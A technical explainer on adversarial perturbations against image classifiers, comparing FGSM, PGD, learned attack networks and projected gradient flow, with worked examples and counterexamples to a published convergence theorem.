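# Learned adversarial attacks and projected gradient flow: training a network to find the worst-case perturbation and checking how close it comes

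## What a worst-case perturbation is, and two ways to look for one

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model's answer worse. The best-known demonstrations come from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph by adding a pattern too faint to notice, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, then mislabelled it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Most attacks compute the change separately for each input. The alternative is to train a second neural network that takes an input and returns the change directly. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack and Convergence of Adversarial Training*, analysed mathematically how closely such a network can approximate the most damaging change.

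### The maximisation problem

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns a score for each class. A loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly those scores fit the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. With the classifier and label fixed, the loss is a function of the input alone, F(x) = L(f(x), y). An attacker changes x to increase this loss, rather than changing f to reduce it as in training.

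The attacker may move the clean input x by at most a distance δ, and the points within that distance form the perturbation ball. Its shape depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation λ is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so the condition ‖λ‖₂ ≤ δ describes a round ball. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates, so ‖λ‖∞ ≤ δ describes a cube with sides of length 2δ. The cube allows every pixel to change by δ at once, while the round ball limits the sum of the squared changes to δ².

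The worst-case perturbation λ* is the solution of

maximise F(x + λ) over all λ with ‖λ‖ ≤ δ.

A pointwise attack solves this problem separately for each input. For images, the pixel values of x + λ must also stay in their legal range, usually 0 to 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues justify a small δ by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier's output should not depend on one. "Worst case" always means worst within the chosen ball, which only roughly approximates the set of images that look the same to a person. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that shifting a whole image by one pixel is nearly invisible but moves it a long way in ℓ2 distance.

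### Searching afresh for each input

For a neural network F is not concave in x. It can have many separate peaks inside the ball, and no practical method guarantees the highest one. The simplest way round this is to pretend that F is a straight slope near x. Its gradient ∇F(x), which gives the rate at which the loss rises along each coordinate, then settles the answer for the cube: move every coordinate by δ in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

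λ = δ · sign(∇F(x)).

It takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with δ = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, it raised the error rate to 99.9% for a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% for a deeper maxout network.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. In the ℓ∞ case the rule is

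xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + γ · sign(∇F(xᵗ))),

where γ is the step size and Π returns any point that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it. (The method climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative loss.) For the cube, Π cuts each coordinate back to within δ of its clean value. For the round ball, Π shrinks the perturbation to length δ whenever it is longer, and the step usually follows the gradient divided by its own length instead of its sign, as in Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*. A run may begin at the clean input or at a random point in the ball, and an attacker can restart from several random points and keep the best result.

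Haldar and Song treat both methods as coarse versions of one continuous path, called projected gradient flow. FGSM is the extreme case, with a single step of size δ. PGD generally finds higher losses than FGSM, which may not reach even a local maximum. However, PGD needs one forward and one backward pass per step, and the attacker has to start over for each image.

### Training one rule for all inputs

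An attack function λ(x, y) is a single rule that maps every input and label to a perturbation. Haldar and Song define the best one within a chosen family of functions as the solution of

maximise E[L(f(x + λ(x, y)), y)] over all λ in the family, with ‖λ(x, y)‖ ≤ δ for every x and y,

where E is the average over the distribution of the data. In the pointwise problem the unknown is one vector, and there are as many problems as inputs. Here the unknown is a whole function and there is one problem in total. The standard of success changes as well. A pointwise attack has to do well on the input at hand, while an attack function has to do well on average, and a good average can hide a minority of inputs on which the function does badly.

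No allowed attack function can cause a higher loss on any input than the worst-case perturbation does, so its average loss can at most equal the average worst-case loss. The two can be equal only if the family of allowed functions contains one that returns a worst-case perturbation for almost every input. The attacker also has only a finite sample to train on, and the trained function may do less well on inputs outside it.

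Amortised optimisation means learning a rule that outputs solutions instead of solving each problem from scratch. The word "amortised" comes from accounting, where it means spreading out a cost, and researchers in variational inference (a way of approximating probability distributions) first applied it to optimisation. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) reports that, for one model trained on MNIST, a network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Those times exclude training the network, so the method saves time overall only if the network is used many times.

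Amos separates fully amortised models, which don't use the objective after training, from semi-amortised ones, which keep using it, usually step by step. An attack network, which outputs the perturbation directly from x and y, is fully amortised. A learned optimiser, which receives the classifier's gradient and outputs the next search step, is semi-amortised. The network can be trained either by penalising its distance from ready-made solutions or by scoring its output with the objective itself. This choice matters a good deal for attacks, because the ready-made solutions would normally come from PGD, and a network that copied them perfectly would copy PGD's failures too. Haldar and Song score the output by the loss, which leaves room for the network to do better than PGD.

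Amos writes about unconstrained minimisation, so the attack problem needs a change of sign in the objective and a way to keep the output inside the ball. Size is a more serious concern because, according to Amos, fully amortised models tend to work best when the solution has hundreds or thousands of coordinates and varies predictably with the input. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 coordinates. Haldar and Song's classification experiments use inputs with two coordinates.

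### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients, which FGSM and PGD both need. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's inputs and outputs. The attacker can train a substitute model on the observed outputs and attack that, hoping the perturbations also fool the original classifier. The attacker can also estimate the gradient by changing one coordinate at a time by a small amount. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that a single gradient takes 120,001 queries for the 200-by-200 colour image.

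An attack network falls between the two. Its training needs gradients that pass through the classifier, but afterwards it produces new perturbations without using the classifier. Haldar and Song call this setting semi-white-box. It puts the network at a disadvantage in any comparison with PGD, which computes the classifier's gradient on every test input. The disadvantage grows if the classifier's owner retrains it, because the network learned to attack the earlier version.

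### Why speed matters: adversarial training

The main defensive use of attacks is adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from perturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

minimise over f: E[max over ‖λ‖ ≤ δ of L(f(x + λ), y)].

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. This formulation is attractive because if the true inner maximum is small for an input, no perturbation in the ball does much harm to it. A small loss under a weak attack does not guarantee this. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, classifiers trained on FGSM perturbations resisted FGSM well but failed against PGD.

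Strong attacks slow training because every batch needs new perturbations for the current classifier. Training with T steps of PGD takes T + 1 forward and backward passes per batch, while standard training takes one. Goodwin and colleagues timed both methods for a 50-layer network on two graphics processors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, standard training took 1.2 hours and training with 7-step PGD took 9.1 hours. On a larger set drawn from ImageNet, the times were 17.7 and 127.5 hours.

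An attack network could replace the inner search with a single forward pass. Haldar and Song train the classifier and attack network in alternation, each against the current state of the other, so the attack network's updates add to the total computation. Goodwin and colleagues instead replaced 7-step PGD with one gradient step from a random starting point, which cut the two adversarial training times to 2.9 and 39.8 hours. The resulting classifiers were more robust than the 7-step ones to small perturbations but less robust to large ones.

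### Linear and logistic models, where the answer is exact

If the loss is linear, one can write down the worst-case perturbation. Suppose there are two input coordinates, the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere and δ = 0.2. A perturbation (λ₁, λ₂) then raises the loss by 2λ₁ + λ₂. In the ℓ∞ cube, each coordinate can reach its limit independently, so the worst-case perturbation is (0.2, 0.2), which raises the loss by 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. That perturbation has length of about 0.283, so it lies outside the round ball of radius 0.2. In the ball, the worst-case perturbation points along the gradient and equals 0.2 · (2, 1)/√5, or about (0.179, 0.089). It raises the loss by 0.2 · √5, or about 0.447.

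FGSM returns (0.2, 0.2), the exact worst case for the cube. PGD with steps of 0.05 reaches the same corner after four steps and stays there. In general, the rise within the cube is δ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the gradient has n coordinates with average absolute value m, the rise is δmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than δ. Goodfellow and colleagues consider this the main reason imperceptible changes do so much damage.

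Logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes, is nearly as simple. It gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−β·x)) for a weight vector β. The loss is curved, but it always rises as β·x moves away from the side of the true label, so the best ℓ∞ perturbation is

λ(x, y) = δ · sign(0.5 − y) · sign(β).

FGSM gives the same answer. With β = (2, 1) and δ = 0.2, the attack adds (0.2, 0.2) to every input with label 0 and (−0.2, −0.2) to every input with label 1. Without the label, an attack function could not determine which of the two to add. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with δ = 0.25 to raise the error of such a model from 1.6% to 99% when classifying handwritten 3s and 7s.

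In linear regression with squared error, the worst-case perturbation also depends on the input. Suppose a model predicts 2x₁ + x₂ and the true value is 1. At the input (0.3, 0.3) the prediction is 0.9, and the worst-case perturbation is (−0.2, −0.2), which lowers it further. At (0.4, 0.3) the prediction is 1.1 and the worst case is (0.2, 0.2). In both cases the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.49. Halfway between the two inputs the prediction is exactly right, so both perturbations increase the error equally, and FGSM fails because the gradient is zero. FGSM finds the exact worst case everywhere else. The best attack is thus a piecewise constant function of input and label, constant within each region and jumping at the border. Haldar and Song treat this as the simplest example of the functions an attack network has to approximate.

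The exactness can fail with a third class. Goodfellow and colleagues note that with several classes, usually no single perturbation lines up with all the weight vectors. Another illustration has a one-dimensional input, δ = 1, a score of 0 for the true class, and scores of x − 1 and −5x − 3 for the other two. At the clean input x = 0, the cross-entropy loss is 0.35 and the gradient is slightly positive. FGSM therefore moves to x = 1, where the loss is 0.69, but the loss at x = −1 is 2.14. PGD from the clean input also ends at x = 1, however many steps it takes, so the statement by Goodwin and colleagues that PGD converges to the optimal solution as the steps increase does not hold in general. A random restart would reach x = −1 nearly half the time.

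The shortfall of a learned attack therefore has two parts. Write λ_PGD for the perturbation that PGD finds and λ_net for the output of the attack network. Then

F(x + λ*) − F(x + λ_net) = [F(x + λ*) − F(x + λ_PGD)] + [F(x + λ_PGD) − F(x + λ_net)].

The second bracket is the attack gap, measured against PGD. Anyone with the classifier can compute it, and it is negative wherever the learned attack beats PGD. The first bracket is never negative, but computing it requires the true maximum, which exact methods can find only for comparatively small networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses were close together, but they concede that isolated, much higher maxima may exist. A small attack gap therefore shows that the learned attack comes close to PGD, but not that PGD comes close to the true maximum.

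## Projected gradient flow and its step-by-step versions

PGD can reach different points for the same image depending on its step size. Shrinking the steps towards zero removes this dependence and gives projected gradient flow, which Haldar and Song use to construct their ideal attack.

### The flow and the projection

Write x⁰ for the clean input and x(t) for the attacker's position at time t, with x(0) = x⁰. Gradient flow moves the position along the gradient, at a speed equal to the gradient's length:

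x′ = ∇F(x),

where x′ is the velocity. By the chain rule, the loss changes along the path at the rate ∇F(x)·x′ = ‖∇F(x)‖₂², which is never negative. If F is continuously differentiable and its local optima all lie inside the input space, as Haldar and Song assume, every path approaches the set of critical points, where the gradient is zero.

Nothing in this equation keeps the path inside the perturbation ball. For a linear loss with gradient (2, 1) everywhere, the position would move off in a straight line for ever. Haldar and Song therefore multiply the gradient by a matrix P(x) that depends on the position:

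x′ = P(x)∇F(x).

The constraints gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 define the ball, and a constraint is active where gᵢ(x) = 0. In the interior no constraint is active, so P is the identity matrix and the path follows the unprojected gradient. On the boundary, P = I − Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹D, where the rows of D are the gradients of the active constraints. This P removes the part of the unprojected gradient perpendicular to the boundary and keeps the part along it. The attack is the total displacement, λ_pgf = lim_{t→∞} x(t) − x⁰.

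The round ball has a single constraint. On its surface, the unit vector n = (x − x⁰)/δ points straight outwards, and the rule becomes

x′ = ∇F − (n·∇F)n.

Suppose δ = 0.2, the clean input is the origin, the gradient is (2, 1), and the path is at (0.12, 0.16) on the circle. Then n = (0.6, 0.8) and n·∇F = 2, so the rule subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves the velocity (0.8, −0.6), perpendicular to n. The path follows the circle until the gradient is parallel to n, at about (0.179, 0.089). No direction along the circle then raises the loss, so the flow stops at the worst-case perturbation already calculated for this loss.

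The cube has one constraint per coordinate, so the rule is even simpler. A coordinate that has reached +δ or −δ stops, while the others keep moving at the rates given by their gradient components. With gradient (2, 1), the path from the origin reaches the face x₁ = 0.2 at time 0.1, when x₂ = 0.1. It then follows that face to the corner (0.2, 0.2), which it reaches at time 0.2. For images, the legal pixel range adds further limits of the same kind.

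The loss never falls along the projected flow. Since P is symmetric and P² = P, the loss changes at the rate ∇FᵀP∇F = ‖P∇F‖₂², which is zero only where the flow is at rest.

### Letting a coordinate leave its face

The rule that Haldar and Song print for the cube multiplies each gradient component by 0 whenever its coordinate is at ±δ. This rightly stops the coordinate from leaving the cube, but it also stops it from moving back inside if its gradient later changes sign. Clipping in PGD has no such effect, because it only undoes moves that end outside the cube. The corrected rule for coordinate i is:

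- xᵢ′ = 0 if xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ = δ and ∂F/∂xᵢ > 0
- xᵢ′ = 0 if xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ = −δ and ∂F/∂xᵢ < 0
- xᵢ′ = ∂F/∂xᵢ otherwise

The difference can be large. Let F(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ − 10x₁x₂, with the clean input at the origin and δ = 0.2, and suppose the attack's random start is (0.2, 0), on the right-hand face of the square. The gradient is (1 − 10x₂, 3 − 10x₁), which equals (1, 1) there. Since x₁ is already at its limit, only x₂ increases. Once x₂ passes 0.1, the gradient in x₁ turns negative. Under the printed rule, x₁ stays where it is and the path ends at (0.2, 0.2) with a loss of 0.4. This is not a local maximum, because decreasing x₁ slightly raises the loss. Under the corrected rule, x₁ moves back across the square and the path ends at (−0.2, 0.2), where the loss is 0.8, the highest value in the square. PGD with signed steps of 0.04 also reaches this point.

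The printed rule for the round ball has the same flaw, because it removes the gradient's component along n even when that component points inwards. The corrected rule removes it only when it points outwards: x′ = ∇F − max(0, n·∇F)n. The loss still never falls under either corrected rule, because each velocity is the gradient minus a part perpendicular to that velocity.

### Saddle points, minima and noise

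The flow stops wherever the gradient is zero, which may not be at a maximum. It can also stop at a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. For example, F = x₁² − x₂² has a saddle point at the origin. A path that starts on the line x₁ = 0 runs into the origin and stays there, although a small move to the left or right would let it climb.

Haldar and Song add a push near each saddle point η:

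x′ = P(x)[∇F(x) + Σ ψ_η(x) ν_η],

where the sum runs over all saddle points. The unit vector ν_η points along the direction of steepest upward curvature, which is the leading eigenvector of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). The weight ψ_η(x) is exp(−1/(r² − ‖x − η‖₂²)) within a distance r of the saddle point and zero elsewhere. A path that arrives at η therefore gets a shove in a direction in which it can climb.

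At the saddle point, the size of the push is exp(−1/r²). Haldar and Song require r < δ, so for δ = 0.2 it is below 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. That is enough in principle, because the distance from a saddle point grows exponentially once the path is off it. But the push only moves the resting point. In the example, the velocity in x₁ becomes 2x₁ + ψ, which is zero at x₁ = −ψ/2, so the resting point shifts left by less than 10⁻¹¹. Haldar and Song state that the push never opposes the gradient near a saddle point, yet just to the left of this one the gradient points left and the push points right.

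None of this matters much for a typical input, because the starting points that lead to an ordinary saddle point inside the ball form a set of zero volume, with or without the push. A random start therefore falls outside that set with probability one.

Paths can also stall on the surface of the ball. For F = x₁ + 5x₂² in a round ball of radius 0.2 about the origin, the flow runs straight to (0.2, 0) and stops there with a loss of 0.2, because the gradient (1, 0) is parallel to n. The loss is higher, 0.25, at (0.1, 0.173) on the same circle. The push doesn't help here, because the gradient at (0.2, 0) isn't zero and so the sum of pushes has no term for that point.

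An attack that starts exactly at a local minimum doesn't move either. The gradient there is zero, and the Hessian at an ordinary minimum has only positive eigenvalues, so the point doesn't count as a saddle and gets no push. The attack returns λ = 0, the least damaging choice in the neighbourhood.

In any case, nobody can list the saddle points of a deep network, and Haldar and Song introduce the push only to prove that an ideal attack exists. For practical use they replace it with random noise. Written out in full, the flow becomes

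dx = P(x)[∇F(x) dt + 2 dB],

where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. Noise dislodges the path from saddle points and also from minima, so it does more than the push it replaces. The price is that a path with constant noise never settles at a maximum. The factor of 2 is also very large for a small ball. Within a time of 0.01, noise of that strength typically moves a coordinate by 0.2, while a gradient of 1 moves it by only 0.01. An attacker who wanted to finish near a maximum would need much weaker noise, or noise that fades.

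Haldar and Song add that PGD already contains noise because it runs on randomly chosen batches of data. This is doubtful for the usual attack on a fixed classifier, where each input has its own perturbation and gradient, and neither depends on the rest of the batch. The random starting point is a more plausible source of randomness in that case. The choice of batch does change the path in the version of PGD that Gu and Guo (2021) use in *An SDE Framework for Adversarial Training, with Convergence and Robustness Analysis*, which averages the gradient over the batch and applies the same perturbation to every input in it.

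### One path worked by hand

A small example shows the flow and its approximations side by side. Let

F(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 5x₂²,

with the clean input at (0, 0) and the cube (here a square) of half-width δ = 0.2. The gradient is (1, 1 − 10x₂). The loss rises steadily with x₁, while in x₂ it peaks at 0.1 and then falls.

Under projected gradient flow, the first coordinate moves at speed 1, so x₁ = t until it reaches the face at time 0.2. The second obeys x₂′ = 1 − 10x₂, whose solution is x₂ = 0.1(1 − e^(−10t)), so it slows down as it nears the peak at 0.1. At time 0.2 the path is at about (0.2, 0.086) and the loss is about 0.249. From then on, x₁ stays on its face and x₂ approaches 0.1 without reaching it. The path converges to (0.2, 0.1), where the loss is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.25. This is the true maximum, because each coordinate is at its best value and that value doesn't depend on the other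 coordinate.

The gradient at the origin is (1, 1), so FGSM moves to (0.2, 0.2), overshoots the peak in x₂, and ends with a loss of 0.20.

PGD with signed steps of 0.04 takes x₁ to its face in five steps. Meanwhile, x₂ moves to 0.04, 0.08 and then 0.12. The gradient in x₂ is +0.2 at 0.08 and −0.2 at 0.12, so x₂ alternates between these two values forever, with a loss of 0.248 at both points. Signed steps don't shorten as the gradient shrinks, so they can keep overshooting a peak inside the ball.

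### Plain gradient steps

The standard way to compute a flow is Euler's method, which treats the velocity as constant for a short time γ and then evaluates it again. With the projection Π back to the ball, this gives

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + γ∇F(xᵏ)),

where k counts the steps. In the example with γ = 0.04, the second coordinate follows the rule x₂ → 0.6x₂ + 0.04. Its distance from the peak at 0.1 shrinks by a factor of 0.6 at each step, and after five steps the position is about (0.2, 0.092). These steps shorten by themselves as the gradient fades, so they settle on the peak instead of hopping over it. They still fail if γ is too large. At γ = 0.2 the second coordinate jumps between 0 and 0.2 without end.

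K steps of size γ cover a time of Kγ, so following the flow for a fixed time T takes about T/γ steps. Gu and Guo instead keep K fixed, in a variant that replaces the hard limit on the perturbation with a penalty. They derive that, up to terms of order γ², the perturbation after K steps is Kγ times the gradient at the clean input. A few very small steps therefore have nearly the same effect as one step K times as long. Gu and Guo also take a continuous-time limit, but it describes how the classifier's parameters change during adversarial training, not the path of the input.

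### Signed steps follow a different flow

Standard PGD in the ℓ∞ case uses sign(∇F) instead of ∇F. Haldar and Song derive the sign from the idea of steepest ascent, in which the attacker takes, among all steps of unit length, the one that rises fastest along the gradient. The answer depends on the norm that measures length:

- In the ℓ2 norm it is the gradient divided by its own length.
- In the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) it changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient component.
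- In the ℓ∞ norm it is the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM.

Haldar and Song then state that as γ goes to zero, signed steps converge to the same continuous dynamics as before. They do not. Dividing the gradient by its length only changes the speed of travel, so ℓ2 steps still trace out the path of the original flow. Taking signs changes the direction. In the limit every coordinate moves at speed 1, however small its gradient component, and the flow is

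xᵢ′ = sign(∂F/∂xᵢ).

*Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) works out the theory of this limit. The paper minimises the negative loss, which is restated here as maximising the loss. Its flow raises the loss as fast as possible while keeping the ℓ∞ speed at or below 1. Inside the ball, the loss must rise at a rate of at least ‖∇F‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, which is the highest rate that any allowed velocity can achieve.

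Ordinary gradient flow belongs to the same family, with a penalty of v²/2 on speed v. Other members replace this penalty with vᵖ/p. As p goes to infinity, the penalty becomes zero for speeds below 1 and infinite for speeds above 1, which leaves only the speed limit. Weigand and colleagues note that the resulting flow typically moves at constant speed until it reaches a local optimum, then stops abruptly. In the hand-worked example, the signed flow reaches x₂ = 0.1 at time 0.1 and stays there, while the original flow only approaches it gradually.

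A zero gradient component needs special care, because the loss is then momentarily indifferent to that coordinate and any speed between −1 and 1 satisfies the condition. Weigand and colleagues therefore describe the flow by a differential inclusion, which lists the permitted velocities at each point instead of fixing a single one:

x′ belongs to the set of v with ‖v‖∞ ≤ 1 for which v·∇F(x) is largest.

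They enforce the cube constraint by setting the loss to minus infinity outside the cube. A face then blocks only outward movement, so this formulation correctly lets a coordinate leave the face when its gradient turns inwards.

The proof that PGD approaches this flow uses a minimising-movement scheme. Each step of the scheme moves to the point of highest loss within ℓ∞ distance γ of the current position and inside the allowed cube. That point is hard to find, but the search becomes easy if the loss is replaced by its tangent plane at the current position. The plane's highest point over the small cube of points within distance γ is the corner that the signed step selects. Weigand and colleagues show that clipping this corner to the allowed cube gives the plane's highest point over the overlap of the two cubes. PGD with signed steps therefore solves the simplified scheme exactly.

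The theorem below assumes a continuously differentiable loss whose gradient changes at a bounded rate. For any fixed time T, there is a sequence of ever smaller step sizes along which the positions of PGD converge to a path of the signed flow at every moment up to T. The theorem gives no error bound for a particular step size and does not cover times after T. It also does not apply to ReLU networks, because their activation function has a kink at zero.

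"Convergence up to subsequences" means convergence along a particular sequence of step sizes. Different sequences might lead to different paths, because the signed flow need not be unique. In an example from Weigand and colleagues, a function of two coordinates depends only on the first. The second coordinate can stay still or move at full speed, and both paths satisfy the definition. PGD would keep it still, since a computer sets the sign of zero to zero, so the example doesn't show that PGD itself fails to converge. Their work leaves full convergence open, and the abstract of the journal version, Weigand, Roith and Burger (2026), includes the same qualification.

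For other norms they prove convergence only up to time T = δ, during which a path with speed at most 1 cannot leave the ball. The obstacle after that is geometric. Suppose a path is at (0.2, 0) on the surface of a round ball of radius 0.2 about the origin, the gradient points along (1, 1), and the step size is 0.1. Stepping and then projecting gives about (0.194, 0.051), which is only about half the permitted distance away. The best point of the ball within reach is about (0.175, 0.097). The projected step moves in the right direction around the surface, but more slowly than the theory of steepest ascent assumes.

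Weigand and colleagues compared the two schemes on "two moons", a standard dataset of points in the plane that form two interleaved half-circles. They trained two small networks on 1,000 points, one with ReLU activations and one with GELU, a smooth substitute. In one illustration, they attacked a point that the ReLU network gave a score of about 0.97 for the true class, using δ = 0.2 and step sizes from 0.2 down to 0.001. To find the highest point at each step of the minimising-movement scheme, they used a search with 30 moving candidate points, because a gradient-based search might have got stuck at a local optimum.

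They then took 50 starting points for each step size and measured the largest ℓ∞ distance between the two paths from each one. The average of these distances shrank towards zero for both networks, and faster for the smooth one. A kink helps explain the slower ReLU result. For the loss x₂ + max(x₁, 0.1) and a start at the origin, the gradient is (0, 1), so a signed step changes only x₂. A search over a cube wider than 0.1 reaches past the kink and finds higher values where x₁ > 0.1. The experiment supports the theorem, but it compares two approximations with each other because nobody can write down the exact flow for a trained network.

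Weigand and colleagues also connect the flow to attack functions. They consider an attacker who shifts a whole data distribution, moving each input by at most δ without changing the labels. For a continuously differentiable loss, the highest average loss this attacker can reach equals the average of the pointwise worst cases. A single function that maps each input and label to a new input can attain it, provided the function is allowed to be discontinuous. They also show that the average loss rises as fast as possible under the speed limit exactly when almost every input follows its own signed flow.

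### Why the two flows can end at different points

If the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on one coordinate, the original flow and the signed flow end at the same point of the cube when they start from the same point. Each coordinate climbs to its own nearest peak or face, and its speed affects only when it arrives. This is why the two flows agree on (0.2, 0.1) in the hand-worked example.

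Speed matters once the coordinates interact, because the position of one coordinate then decides which way is uphill for another. Consider

F(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + 5(x₁ − 2x₂)²,

again from the origin with δ = 0.2. The gradient is (3 + 10s, 1 − 20s), where s = x₁ − 2x₂. At the start it is (3, 1), and both coordinates begin to rise.

The original flow moves three times as fast in x₁ as in x₂, so s becomes positive and grows. Once s exceeds 0.05, the gradient in x₂ is negative, so the path turns downwards and ends at (0.2, −0.2) with a loss of 2.2. The signed flow moves equally fast in both coordinates, so s becomes negative. Both gradient components then stay positive until the path stops at (0.2, 0.2), a local maximum within the square with a loss of 1.0.

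PGD shows the same difference. Five plain gradient steps with γ = 0.04 reach (0.2, −0.2). Signed steps go to (0.2, 0.2) whatever their size, so making them smaller never brings them closer to the original flow. Haldar and Song point out that steepest-ascent methods in different norms generally share the same rate of convergence, but methods with the same rate can still converge to different points.

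The signed flow can also be the stronger attack. Adding a smooth bump of height 2 centred on the corner (0.2, 0.2), narrow enough to leave the original flow's path unchanged, would raise the signed result to 3.0 and leave the original at 2.2. Inside a cube, plain and signed steps have the same possible end points, but they can reach different ones from the same start.

Haldar and Song derive their ideal attack from the original flow, and in their experiments they treat PGD with small steps as a discrete approximation to it. For the ℓ∞ attack, however, signed PGD approximates the signed flow. An attack network could therefore match signed PGD closely on every input and still be far from the end points of the flow in their theory. Even a network that reproduced those end points exactly could show a large attack gap, positive or negative.

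## How far the flow's end point can be from the true best attack

PGD normally climbs until no small allowed move raises the loss. Haldar and Song claim more for the flow. Their Theorem 2.1, which is false as stated, says that the flow's end point is the best pointwise attack, meaning the point of highest loss anywhere in the perturbation ball. If that were true, comparing a learned attack with the flow would be the same as comparing it with the worst-case perturbation. A loss function of one variable is enough to disprove the theorem.

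### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns the flow with the added push near saddle points, started at the clean input and run for unlimited time. It assumes that:

- the loss F is twice continuously differentiable almost everywhere
- F has finitely many critical points, and the Hessian has no zero eigenvalue at any of them
- any two critical points are at least δ apart
- the push acts only within some radius smaller than δ around each saddle point

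The proof applies two standard tests from constrained optimisation to the end point x*. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions require

∇F(x*) = Σ μᵢ∇gᵢ(x*), with every μᵢ ≥ 0,

where μᵢ is zero for any constraint gᵢ that is not active. In other words, the gradient is either zero or points straight out of the ball, so no allowed direction raises the loss to first order. The second-order condition covers the directions in which the loss is level to first order. It requires the loss to curve downwards along them, after a correction for the curvature of the ball's surface.

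A point that passes both tests is a local maximum. Its loss is higher than that of every other allowed point in some neighbourhood, but the tests don't cover points further away. If the loss were concave, a local maximum would also be global, but the theorem doesn't assume concavity. Haldar and Song's main text fairly describes the flow as able to "locally solve" the problem, but their proof ends with the claim that x* is optimal. They then extend this claim to attack functions, a step that depends on the pointwise claim being true.

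Even the weaker claim has exceptions. The loss F = x₁ + 5x₂² from the previous section has no critical points, so the conditions on critical points hold automatically. But in the round ball, the flow stops at (0.2, 0), where moving either way along the circle raises the loss. The proof misses this case because it relies on the inference that a loss that rose along the path and then levelled off must curve downwards in every allowed direction, when the path only provides evidence about the direction from which it arrived.

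The assumptions also fit ReLU classifiers badly. Within a region where no ReLU unit switches on or off, the ten scores of an MNIST classifier are linear functions of the 784 pixels, so at least 774 independent directions leave all ten scores unchanged. If the gradient is zero at one point inside the region, it is zero at every nearby point along those directions. The loss therefore has either no critical points inside each region or infinitely many, and the Hessian has zero eigenvalues at every critical point.

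### A counterexample in one dimension

Suppose the input has a single coordinate, the clean input is 0, δ = 1, and the loss is

F(x) = u² + 0.5u³, where u = x − 0.1.

The derivative is 2u + 1.5u², which is zero at u = 0 and u = −4/3. The second derivatives there are 2 and −2, so the loss has a minimum at x = 0.1 and a maximum at about x = −1.23, just outside the ball. These critical points are 1.33 apart, as the theorem requires. There are no saddle points, so the push never acts.

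At the clean input the derivative is about −0.19, so the flow moves left. The derivative is still negative at x = −1, where the flow reaches the edge of the ball and stops with a loss of 0.54. This end point passes both tests in the proof. The true maximum loss is 1.17, at the opposite edge, x = 1, so the flow achieves less than half of the possible increase. FGSM and PGD started from the clean input also end at x = −1.

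The theorem would still fail if it required more space between the critical points, because a single minimum inside the ball is enough to separate two peaks on its boundary. Changing 0.5 to 0.25 in the formula puts the critical points 2.67 apart, which is more than the width of the ball. The flow still goes left and ends at a loss of 0.88, while the loss at x = 1 is 0.99.

Real classifiers could easily produce this situation. Training lowers the loss on clean inputs, so a clean input often sits near a local minimum of the loss. The gradient there gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest locally, but the loss may reach higher values in the opposite direction.

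### Restarts

Random restarts would usually solve the one-dimensional problem. Every start to the right of x = 0.1 leads to the true maximum, and that region is 45% of the interval from −1 to 1. If ten starts are drawn uniformly from the interval, the probability that all of them miss the maximum is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%.

A random start is much less likely to reach the best attack when there are more coordinates. Suppose the loss is a sum of 20 terms, each with this shape in its own coordinate. The highest loss is 23.5, at the corner where every coordinate equals 1. A random start reaches that corner only if all 20 coordinates begin on the side that flows toward 1, which has probability 0.45²⁰, or about 1 in 8.6 million. The flow from the clean input moves every coordinate away from 1 and ends at a loss of 10.9, the lowest of any corner.

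Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts and found similar final losses, which is good evidence that PGD's result doesn't depend much on where it starts. It also makes a higher peak with a large basin unlikely, because 100,000 starts would almost certainly have found a basin that filled even 0.01% of the ball. But the worst case could still lie in a far smaller basin.

Different random starts can also reach similar losses because there are many coordinates. If the same example has 784 coordinates, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, the final loss of a random start is a sum of 784 independent terms. This loss has a mean of 649 and a standard deviation of about 9. Even the best of 100,000 starts would almost certainly stay below 700, while the true maximum is 921. An experimenter would see final losses within a few per cent of each other and might conclude that they were all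 close to the maximum.

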